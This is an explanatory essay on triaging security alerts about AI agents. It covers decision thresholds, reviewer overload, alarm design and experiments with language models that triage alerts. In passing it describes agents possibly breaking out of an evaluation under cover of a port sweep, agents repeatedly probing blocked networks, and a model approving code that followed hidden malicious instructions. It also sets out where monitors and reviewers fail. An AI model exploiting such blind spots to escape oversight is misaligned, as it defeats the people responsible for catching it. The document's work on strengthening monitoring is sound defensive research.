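A triager who can run more than one check needs a rule for when to stop. Abraham Wald developed one in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945, reprinted 1992). The triager updates the odds after each new piece of evidence, escalates if they reach an upper boundary, closes the alert if they reach a lower one, and otherwise keeps investigating.

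If several independent checks are available, each as good as the one above, a simple version of the rule is to stop when the suspicious results outnumber the clean ones by two, or the reverse. Starting from 1.6%, two suspicious results raise the probability to 57%, and two clean ones lower it to 0.02%. One of each leaves it at 1.6%. The triager would need 2.4 checks on average, and the expected loss would fall from 0.52 to about 0.29 units. A triager who fixed the number of checks in advance and followed the majority would need five to make as few errors.

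Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* gives an example, distinguishing a signal from noise, in which the SPRT needs on average a third to a half as many observations as a test with a fixed number.

The proof is for a choice between two precisely specified possibilities, whereas real incidents take many forms. The checks must also be independent, so each should use a different record or method. Each extra check gives a real incident more time to do damage, which lowers the upper boundary.

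### When the costs are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a missed incident costs. The worst incidents are rare, and some have never happened, so the figure of 200 is a guess. The triager can still find out how much the guess matters by repeating the calculation with others. For the 1.6% alert, the expected costs are:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Close | Escalate at once | Check first |
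|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 | **0.23** |
| 1 to 200 | 0.5% | 3.2 | 0.98 | **0.52** |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% | 32 | **0.98** | 3.4 |

Without the check, the decision depends on whether the ratio is above or below 1 to 62. If the check is available, running it first is the best choice at any ratio between about 1 to 14 and 1 to 490. Two colleagues who disagree about whether a missed incident is 20 or 400 times as bad as a needless escalation can therefore agree to run the check. At 1 to 2,000 the check is not worth running, because even a clean result would leave the probability above the threshold.

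Medical researchers do something similar with *decision-curve analysis*, which compares policies, including simple defaults such as treating everyone or no one, across all the thresholds that people consider plausible. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in heart surgery, finds that researchers rarely do this analysis, so for most published models, nobody knows whether they would improve decisions. A security team could make the same comparison with its past alerts and refine its cost estimates only where the best policy changes across that range.

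If triagers guess that a missed incident is more than about 12,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, they would have to escalate even the 96,931 sessions that neither monitor flagged under the formula, which is too many for any team to review.

### When reviewers cannot read everything

A low threshold can overload reviewers long before that point. In the running example, every session that at least one monitor flags is above 0.5%. If the 100,000 sessions are one day's traffic, the rule sends reviewers 3,069 sessions that day, of which 2,977 are harmless. That volume would be a problem even if fatigue didn't also worsen reviewers' decisions.

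Suppose the team can handle 100 false positives a day. The number of incidents it finds depends heavily on which sessions it reads first:

| Order of review | Real incidents found, of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Random order among flagged sessions | 3 |
| Sessions flagged by both monitors first, then those flagged by A alone | 49 |
| The same, after an automatic check of sessions flagged by one monitor | 60 |

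All three rows use the same threshold and differ only in ranking. The last row assumes that the automatic check is as accurate as the one above and independent of both monitors. At AIDA's price, checking the 3,001 sessions that only one monitor flagged would cost about $330 a day.

In the second row, the team reads all 68 sessions that both monitors flagged, but only about 80 of the 2,010 that A alone flagged. The budget has raised the effective threshold from 0.5% to 1.6%, because each needless escalation now also takes time away from another alert. The team should record that it left the other sessions unread for lack of time. If it closes them without that note, they will look as if someone judged them safe.

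The calculation also shows whether the budget is too small. To find one more incident among the sessions that A alone flagged, the team would have to review about 62 more harmless ones. Those reviews would use 62 units and finding the incident would save 200, so the company should add reviewers.

Hospitals face a stricter version of this limit. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much value a model for intensive-care admissions loses when only three beds are free. The hospital can recover some of that value by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, although a false positive then does more harm. A security team could likewise pull engineers from other work on busy days, but only for alerts well above the usual threshold.

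Setting a threshold in advance does not reliably keep the workload within a limit. Canale fixed thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others, aiming for no more than ten false positives a day. The better methods averaged between 8.7 and 11.0, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven periods. A team can instead read a fixed number of the highest-ranked cases each day. With ten cases a day, each containing all the alerts on one person or machine, Canale's method that links related entities found 46% of the attacks, while tuned rules found 25%.

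A sophisticated ranking can do worse than random order. *CT0* (2026) grouped 1.59 million alerts into 47,064 records and allowed reviewers to read a quarter of them. Ranking the records by a simple count kept 42.4% of those linked to attacks. A language model's ranking kept 6.0%, while a random choice would have kept about 25%. The model's input was little more than the type of each alert and a rough count. These percentages measure records rather than attacks. An earlier version of the model kept only 7.8% of the records but covered 30 of the 48 attack stages. A team should compare a ranking with a simple count and with random order before trusting it.

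### A decision table

The table below combines probability, severity and reversibility. It uses the check from the running example and assumes the team has enough reviewers. "Reversible" means people could still undo or prevent the harm after the check. "Irreversible" means most of the harm would be permanent by then.

| Cost of a missed incident, in units | Harm during the check | Close if p is below | Check first if p is | Escalate at once if p is above |
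|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | Reversible | 1.1% | 1.1–28% | 28% |
| 20 | Irreversible | 4.8% | – | 4.8% |
| 200 | Reversible | 0.11% | 0.11–3.8% | 3.8% |
| 200 | Irreversible | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | Reversible | 0.01% | 0.01–0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | Irreversible | 0.05% | – | 0.05% |

The table shows that the 1.6% alert can call for closing, investigating or escalating, depending on the circumstances. The triager should close it if a missed incident would cause a loss of 20 units and an investigation would come too late, and escalate it at once if the loss would be 2,000. If the loss would be 200 units, the triager should investigate first when the harm is reversible and escalate when it is not.

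Pausing the agent during the check can move a case from an irreversible row to a reversible one, if the pause actually stops the activity. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts relies on this. If the pause would destroy days of work, the triager has to count that loss against checking.

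## Why people close real alerts, and what alert design changes

A triager who knows the right threshold can still close a real alert. People overlook things they rarely find, and they stop responding to alarms that have usually been wrong. Their organisation can also encourage them to close real alerts, for instance when a manager judges analysts by how many tickets they close. But most alerts should be closed, so just making people more suspicious would take time away from the few real ones.

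### People miss what they rarely find

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people doing a visual search miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When they cut prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers.

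Only 4% of monitor A's alerts in the running example are real. If reviewers missed 30% of the 80 incidents it flags, they would lose 24, more than the 20 that A fails to flag. The 30% comes from a visual search, whereas triagers can search a log by keyword and come back to it later, so their miss rate could be much lower. But many triagers look for far rarer targets. At the US supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted 115 million alerts and 11 successful attacks over four years. Four of the 11 attacks raised no relevant alert, so analysts there could expect an alert about a successful attack roughly once every seven months.

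Part of this effect is sensible, because someone who answers "nothing there" more readily when targets are rare will make fewer mistakes in total. But that is the wrong trade-off if a miss is 200 times as harmful as a needless escalation. Attention also lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

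The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce it, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms. Rewards can also help, though rewarding analysts for each closed ticket encourages the common answer. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still affected them more than reward did.

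### Alarms with a poor record

People also adjust how often they respond to an alarm based on how often it has been right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all or none.

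Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms works badly, both for making correct decisions and for catching real events. If 25% of alarms are true and a person can't tell which, answering a random quarter of them gives the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for ignoring them all. Matching also catches only one in four real events, while answering every alarm catches them all.

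The result is worse when incidents are rarer. In the running example, Monitor A alone flags 2,010 sessions, of which 32 (1.6%) are real incidents. A reviewer who matched that rate by opening 1.6% of the flagged sessions would open about 32 and, if they were chosen at random, would find half an incident on average.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found that averages can hide what individuals do. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the product. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90% by changing how common bad containers were.

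In the first of their four experiments, people had no way to check an alarm. The average response rate looked much like matching at the lower levels of precision, but most of the 56 participants responded to nearly all alarms or almost none. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 people ignored over 90% of them, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. A security team that investigates 40% of alerts on average may likewise consist of some people who investigate nearly everything and others who close nearly everything, in which case what happens to an alert would depend on who is on shift.

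Ignoring alarms because so many have been false is called the *cry-wolf effect*. In this experiment it was rational, because participants lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, and ignoring the alarm left more time for arithmetic. Manzey and colleagues conclude that if nobody can check an alarm and misses are much worse than false alarms, operators need binding orders to respond instead of a choice.

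### When people can check

The second experiment added a button that showed the container's true condition. Using it took people away from their arithmetic for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, people checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored more than 90% of them.

The third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, but the pattern changed little. The fourth added a third task, which increased the workload, and people with the least reliable alarm again ignored most of its alarms. Three of the 12 people in that group ignored over 90%. Workload therefore mattered more than the length of the check.

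Checking alarms takes time from other work. People whose alarms were right half the time or less completed 19% fewer arithmetic tasks on average in the second experiment than in the first. Manzey and colleagues call some of this checking "over-checking", since a person could have ignored the least reliable alarm and been right 90% of the time. That judgement depends on the experiment's equal penalties. With the costs used in the running example, a check can be worthwhile even when the chance of a real incident is well below 1%.

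Evidence from real control rooms also suggests that frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records surrounding 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded.

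The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because a controller can look at the radar and judge whether two aircraft are converging, much as the students in the second experiment could look inside the container. A controller who acts before the alert is evidently already watching the traffic. However, the comparison covers only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways. Slightly more than half of their alerts were true, which is a very good record by the standards of computer security. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from one West African system as false. Wickens and colleagues' finding may not extend to a system like that.

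Many security analysts don't get the evidence that controllers have. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about commercial tools that came with one sentence of explanation and secret detection logic. One said he could not respect an alarm without seeing why it fired. Another said he might see the few bytes that matched a rule but not enough of what followed to tell whether anything bad had happened. A third said analysts cannot see the raw text of encrypted traffic.

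An alert about an AI agent should come with the passage that triggered it, the agent's assignment and the matching entries from a log that the agent cannot edit. Opening them should take seconds. Even excellent records could lose most of their value if a tired reviewer has to request them from another team.

### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms usually reduce compliance and misses usually reduce reliance, although Manzey and colleagues cite some studies in which false alarms also reduced reliance.

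In the second experiment, reliance was very sensitive to misses. People checked none of the green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, the same drop in accuracy led them to check only about 9%.

The participants knew how often the alarm missed something, because a buzzer had sounded after each wrong decision during practice and the researchers had then shown them the true numbers. Triagers seldom get this information, because a missed incident may go unnoticed. In the running example, 99.98% of the sessions that monitor A does not flag contain no real incident. A reviewer could sample those unflagged sessions for years without finding a reason to doubt the monitor, even though they contain a fifth of all real incidents.

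*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without using other available evidence. A more reliable alarm can encourage it. In the second experiment, people made the right decision after 98% of alarms when only 10% of the alarms were real, and after 82% when 70% were real. They did better with the less reliable alarm because they checked it, while they often accepted the more reliable alarm's red light without checking.

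Having a language model investigate alerts before a person sees them creates this situation by design. If the model's verdicts are right 99% of the time, the reviewer has little reason to look further, and each uneventful day reinforces the habit. Reviewers also need to know the subject the alert concerns. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of an AI agent that handles new clients at a bank, where a reviewer may have to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against someone. A reviewer who is skilled at triage but knows nothing about lending can do little except agree with the machine.

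### "It is only a test"

An innocent explanation can be true and still end an investigation too early. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to a cyber evaluation and let the run continue. The sweep had come from the evaluation, but so would a sweep by agents breaking out of it, so knowing the source did little to help them tell normal evaluation activity from a breakout. Language models that triage alerts can make the same mistake.

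An explanation is useful only if it predicts something the triager can check. If the sweep is part of the test, it should target only machines that the test allows. Even one target outside that set would count against the explanation, and looking for one takes much less time than reading the agents' transcripts.

One of the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed handled such a case well. A customer's network was making a large number of connections to another company. The analysts researched the two firms and learned that the customer had recently bought the other one. This gave them a specific reason that anyone could verify, so they did not have to close the alert on a guess that there was some business reason. Another analyst's team was surprised by a customer whose network went quiet on Fridays, and now looks up a customer's location and working hours in advance.

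The way people record such cases also affects later decisions. Survey findings differ on whether false positives are a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which security analysts did not consider them serious, but 14 of the 20 practitioners in their own survey agreed that their tools frequently produced them. This may be partly because "false positive" covers both a broken rule and a benign trigger. If a team records both under the same name, its staff learn to see the tool as unreliable, when it has often correctly detected something that the organisation permits.

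A benign trigger also needs a more exact record than a false alarm. A reviewer who relied on "Port sweeps from cyber evaluations are harmless" would dismiss an alert about a sweep that was part of an escape. The record should cover only the permitted scan and have an expiry date, as in "This evaluation may scan these 40 machines until Friday."

### When deviations become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a slower version of this process the *normalisation of deviance*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced how NASA and the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets came to accept damage to the boosters' rubber seals. The design did not allow for such damage, but shuttles kept returning safely, and reviewers accepted a little more of it each time as a tolerable risk. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and the seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan found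 that the people involved had largely followed the procedures for assessing risk, and that those procedures had allowed the standard to shift.

A record of harmless cases is evidence that triagers can reasonably use, but its strength is easy to overestimate. Suppose a team has investigated 20 similar alerts and found all of them harmless. If one in seven such alerts were real, a run of 20 harmless ones would still happen about 5% of the time, so the team cannot confidently rule out a rate as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to the 0.5% threshold from the running example would take about 600 harmless cases in a row.

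Those 600 cases count as evidence only if someone established that each was harmless. An alert that a triager closed without checking adds nothing, because nobody knows what caused it. If the next triager counts it as a precedent anyway, each unchecked closure makes the record look more reassuring.

Repetition can itself also be a warning, as when agents keep trying to reach a blocked part of a network. Comparing each new case with the original rule, as well as with the last case someone accepted, is a useful safeguard. When a team decides to tolerate a deviation, it can write down the limits of that tolerance and what would end it.

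### Pressure and ownership

Pressure on analysts can lead them to close too many alerts or escalate too many. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security operations centres judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which penalises those who take difficult alerts seriously. But analysts at outside firms that monitor customers' networks often escalated too many alerts, because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they missed something. Both groups were protecting themselves against the error that their employer or customer would notice. Telling either group to be more careful would do little while the incentives stay the same.

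Production pressure affects both the people who run a system and those who monitor it. When two employees warned about monitoring, OpenAI executives answered that tests had to move quickly for models to be released on time. A triager who knows that a pause would delay a release has a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, even if nobody asks for one.

An alert can also fail after the first triager has handled it correctly. Months before a large theft of card data in 2013, the American retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware-detection tool. It detected the attackers' malware, and Target's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the centre in Minneapolis. People there had more authority, but they took no action, and apparently nobody treated the alarm as theirs to resolve. Staff had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi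 and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made people sceptical of the tool, and point out that many centres avoid automatic responses for fear of disrupting the business.

When responsibility is divided, a triager may also lack information. At one centre that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, analysts could be asked to judge alerts about a classified network whose diagrams they were not allowed to see. An outside firm may have no authority to shut anything down. In a small internal team, by contrast, an analyst could ask the manager, who sat three feet away. Larger organisations need a substitute for that conversation. At the least, each open alert should have one named owner until another named person accepts it.

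### Graded warnings

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a display that instead showed how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. The researchers concluded that such displays could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* compared three versions of the chemical plant's alarm, using 44 students who could not check the containers. Each version raised 68 alerts in 100 trials, and 43% of the alerts were real. The first version showed every alert in red. The second showed 16 in red, of which 88% were real, and 52 in yellow, of which 29% were real. The third kept the same red alerts but split the yellow ones into 18 amber alerts, of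 which 50% were real, and 34 yellow alerts, of which 18% were real.

People acted on all the red alerts in both graded versions. With two colours, they acted on 12 of the 52 yellow alerts. With three, they acted on 12 of the 18 amber alerts and just one of the 34 yellow ones. Since they had no way to tell alerts of the same colour apart, these averages and the reliability of each colour give the expected number of errors:

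| Alert colours | Alerts acted on, of 68 | Needless repairs | Faults left alone after an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red only | 38 | 22 | 13 |
| Red and yellow | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 29 | 9 | 9 |

The graded alarms more than halved needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, although 44 participants could easily be too few to detect a modest one. They suspect that people simplified the three-colour version, treating red and amber as "act" and yellow as "ignore". If so, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

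A company might use red for sessions that both monitors flagged, which have a 71% chance of being real incidents, and yellow for sessions that only monitor A flagged, which have a 1.6% chance. If reviewers acted on yellow alerts as rarely as the students with three colours did, they would find about one of the 32 real incidents in that group. Yet when a missed incident is 200 times as bad as a needless escalation, 1.6% is well above the threshold below which reviewers should close an alert.

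Colour-coding alerts by probability alone encourages people to ignore unlikely but severe incidents. Basing the colours on the required action would be safer. A yellow alert could mean "run this check before closing", and the system could run the check automatically and keep the alert open until the result arrives. The reviewer would still see the probability but would not have to decide what action it calls for.

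### Grouping alerts and limiting their number

A single cause can produce hundreds of alerts. One of the attacks at the supercomputing centre produced 1,101, and a reviewer who opened each separately would learn very little after the first few. Grouping them into one case saves that work and puts the weak signals about an agent together, where a person can see the pattern.

But grouping alerts can hide a new development. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a similar problem in industrial control rooms. When alarms kept switching on and off, operators tended to acknowledge them before finding out where they came from. On some panels, an acknowledged alarm then stayed lit like all the others, so when many alarms were on, operators had trouble telling which was the latest. Security software can cause the same problem if it silently adds a new alert to a case that someone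 has already judged harmless. The case should reopen when a new kind of alert arrives or the activity spreads to another machine, and the display should show what has changed since the last decision.

In the 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. A process upset had disturbed the flow into one of the refinery's units, where an outlet valve was stuck shut but the control system showed it as open. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the alarms overwhelmed the operators and that the layout of their screens made the cause difficult to understand.

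According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the operators eventually realised something was wrong and tried to send the excess fluid to a flare, where it would burn off. The flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way, releasing about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. Few people were at work because it was a Sunday, but the explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

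*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive alarms among several failings. Others were that the screens gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to notice that the valve's indicator could not be right, though they would not have freed the valve or strengthened the pipe.

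Industrial guidance now limits how many alarms one person should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. It treats fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar figures. IChemE's lessons from Milford Haven recommend limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and documenting the response each one requires.

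At one alert every ten minutes, reviewing the 3,069 sessions flagged each day in the running example would take 64 eight-hour shifts. That estimate is optimistic, because investigating an agent's transcript can take much longer than responding to a familiar alarm. The company has to reduce the number of alerts that reach people by grouping them, running automatic checks and removing rules that never lead to action.

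A team could get down to an average of six alerts an hour by raising every threshold, but that would also suppress alerts for real incidents. Even a team that meets the average on every quiet day can have a system that fails in an emergency, when a serious incident may set off many monitors at once. This is why it helps that EEMUA 191 has one figure for the average and another for the worst ten minutes.

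### Showing disagreement, and asking for a judgement first

Many systems combine the scores from several monitors into one before a person sees the case. Suppose two monitors give suspicion scores of 9 and 1 on one case, and both give 5 on another. Both cases average 5, but they call for different work. In the first, the reviewer needs to find out why only one monitor gave a high score, whereas in the second, both scores are inconclusive.

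A better display would keep the combined estimate for ranking and show the separate results beside it. For the running example, it could read: "Monitor A: alert. Monitor B: examined the session, no alert. Chance of a real incident: 1.6%." Analysts already work this way when they can. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that he found no single source useful on its own. Others respected alarms that combined several sources, partly because they had written the rules themselves and knew what each one meant.

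Reviewers may have too much to read, so results from monitors that use the same language model can go on one line. Manzey and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues found that people decide better when they can see what an alarm is based on. This supports showing reviewers when monitors disagree, but only indirectly, because both teams tested people with one alarm system at a time.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the model's verdict may also matter. If the screen opens with "Model's verdict: benign, 98% confident", the reviewer is likely to read the log as support for that verdict. The system could instead show the evidence first, ask for a provisional decision with a short reason, and then reveal the verdict. The reviewer could still change the decision, but the system would keep both versions.

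Suppose a model would close 10% of real incidents, a reviewer working alone would also close 10%, and an alert is closed only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1% of real incidents. If the reviewer always accepts the model's verdict, they miss 10%, the same as with no review. Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between, since both can be misled by the same log. A company can measure where its reviewers fall only if it records their judgments before they see the model's verdict.

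This takes longer than confirming a verdict, and under a heavy workload people would probably type whatever gets them to the next screen. A team could reserve it for severe alerts and a random sample of the rest. When the reviewer and the model disagree, the alert should go to a second person who has seen neither answer, because a colleague who is told "the model marked it benign but Anna isn't sure" knows which answer would close the ticket.

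## Letting language models triage alerts

Monitors in the running example flag 3,069 sessions a day, far more than a team can read. A language model could read them all, and some companies now let models close alerts without human review. Whether this is safe depends mainly on how often the model closes an alert about a real incident. In the experiments below, that rate ranged from a few per cent to more than 80%.

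### How a model triages an alert

The model starts with the alert, which lists the rule that fired, the time, the machine and the matching log entry. It then uses a fixed set of search tools to request records, such as other alerts from the same machine or everything one account did in the past hour. A program runs each search and returns the results. When the model determines that it has enough information, it outputs a verdict (close or escalate) and its reasons.

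A model that has to find its own evidence can search for the wrong thing or stop too early. A benchmark that supplies the evidence can't test for these errors. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on security incidents and supplied a selected network recording with each alert. Even with this evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning and reliability needed to improve.

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test the searching as well. It replays four days of logs from a simulated company network, including a staged attack, and the model has to find its own evidence for one alert at a time. Of the 1,247 alerts in the main test, 225 came from the attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

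| Method | What the model does | Searches allowed |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 5 per run |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 10 |

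All five closed a large share of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, did best but still closed 40.4% of them. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and closed 70.2%.

The five methods often missed different attack alerts, even though they used the same model. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the methods did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), along with 143 harmless ones. That would have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14% for a single method.

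### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

Many of the errors came from searches that returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, closed 80%.

An empty search result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. The counts in this experiment suggest that an empty result was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. The five methods together made 1,148 closures without finding any records, and 211 of those closures (18.4%) were of attack alerts, about the same as the share of attacks in the whole sample (18.0%).

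This habit is hard to notice because the other 937 closures were correct. In a company where attacks are much rarer, nearly all closures would be correct.

The models also tended to gather less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and three of the other methods showed the same pattern. Some attacks may leave fewer records to find, so the pattern doesn't prove that thin evidence caused the wrong closures. But closing an alert ends the investigation, so it should require a more thorough search than escalating does.

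### Asking the model to check its own verdict

Having the model review its verdict before anyone acted on it made triage less accurate in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and overturned 132, and the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed a verdict, the model had found no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

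Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one. The researchers tested ten models on actions such as code changes and emails. In one setting, models judging in the original conversation were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

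Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce the bias, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably remove it. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. Developers who test a self-checking model on prepared examples will therefore tend to overrate it.

A new conversation may not be enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had models look for them. Reviewing in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and reviewing in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) reports that repeating the review in the original session did worse than either, at 21.7%.

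One new-session review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song, who works alone, excluded one set of sessions because its records might not have been genuine model output. The remaining sessions with the original model also lack raw output that anyone could check.

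There is therefore fairly good evidence against asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation, but still little evidence for any particular kind of independent review.

### A committed verdict, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to the failures they had found. It splits the work between a program and three models. In the main test, all three models were GPT-4.1 with different instructions.

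1. An investigator requests up to five searches. The program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. Nobody can overwrite these entries later.
2. The investigator commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. A challenger sees the verdict and the records but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the verdict, or for missing information that could change it.
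4. A judge decides. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Closing requires evidence that the activity was harmless, or a search complete enough to justify ending the investigation. If something important is missing, the judge can order another round, up to a total of three.

In one case, a mail account logged in successfully seven times in three minutes. The investigator reported 95% confidence that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person. The challenger replied that the logins all came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting, and the judge correctly closed the alert.

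On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), only 12 of which were harmless. It searched about twice as much before closing an alert as before escalating one.

### How much AIDA's result proves

A much simpler system could have done better on this test. Two detection rules, both of which fire when a web server rejects requests as faulty, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and escalated no harmless ones, giving it an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for AIDA.

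The test can't distinguish a model that investigates well from one that merely tends to treat web errors as attacks. Still, nobody could have chosen that program without seeing the answers, and at most companies faulty web requests also have innocent causes. AIDA's instructions may have encouraged the model to treat web errors as attacks. According to them, the alert may be the only sign of a scan or similar event, so finding nothing else does not make it harmless. That advice is sound, but it also suited this test, where 220 of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan.

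Of the five attack alerts of other kinds, AIDA missed all three from a scan for network services and one of the two from an attempt to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but the intruder's attempt to gain administrator rights matters far more than another failed request for a web page. Some of AIDA's seven misses may have been unavoidable, since three of them matched harmless entries in the logs except for their time and process number.

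Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, far more than most security teams would see. If 1% of alerts were attacks and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only 45% of the alerts it escalated would be attacks.

The researchers also removed parts of AIDA to see which ones mattered, using 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

| Version | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
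|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger, challenger decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.74 for the best of the five earlier methods on the full sample. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the investigator's search method and instructions. Adding both reviewers prevented four needless escalations but caught no additional attacks, and it used more than five times as many tokens. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless escalation, that benefit is too small to justify the extra tokens.

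The full test gave a similar result. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert. It never reversed a decision by the investigator to close an attack alert. *CORTEX* (2025), another system that divides triage among several models, also reports substantially fewer false positives than a single model. AIDA's results don't show that having an independent judge reduces missed attacks, though it may well do so.

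AIDA also did well on a second set of recordings, catching 19 of the 20 attack alerts. Attacks made up 6% of the 337 alerts and included password cracking and data theft. With so few attack alerts, AIDA's true recall could be between about 76% and 99%. In the one miss, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once and found just the original alert, and neither the challenger nor the judge objected. A challenger that sees only the investigator's records can easily miss the same evidence.

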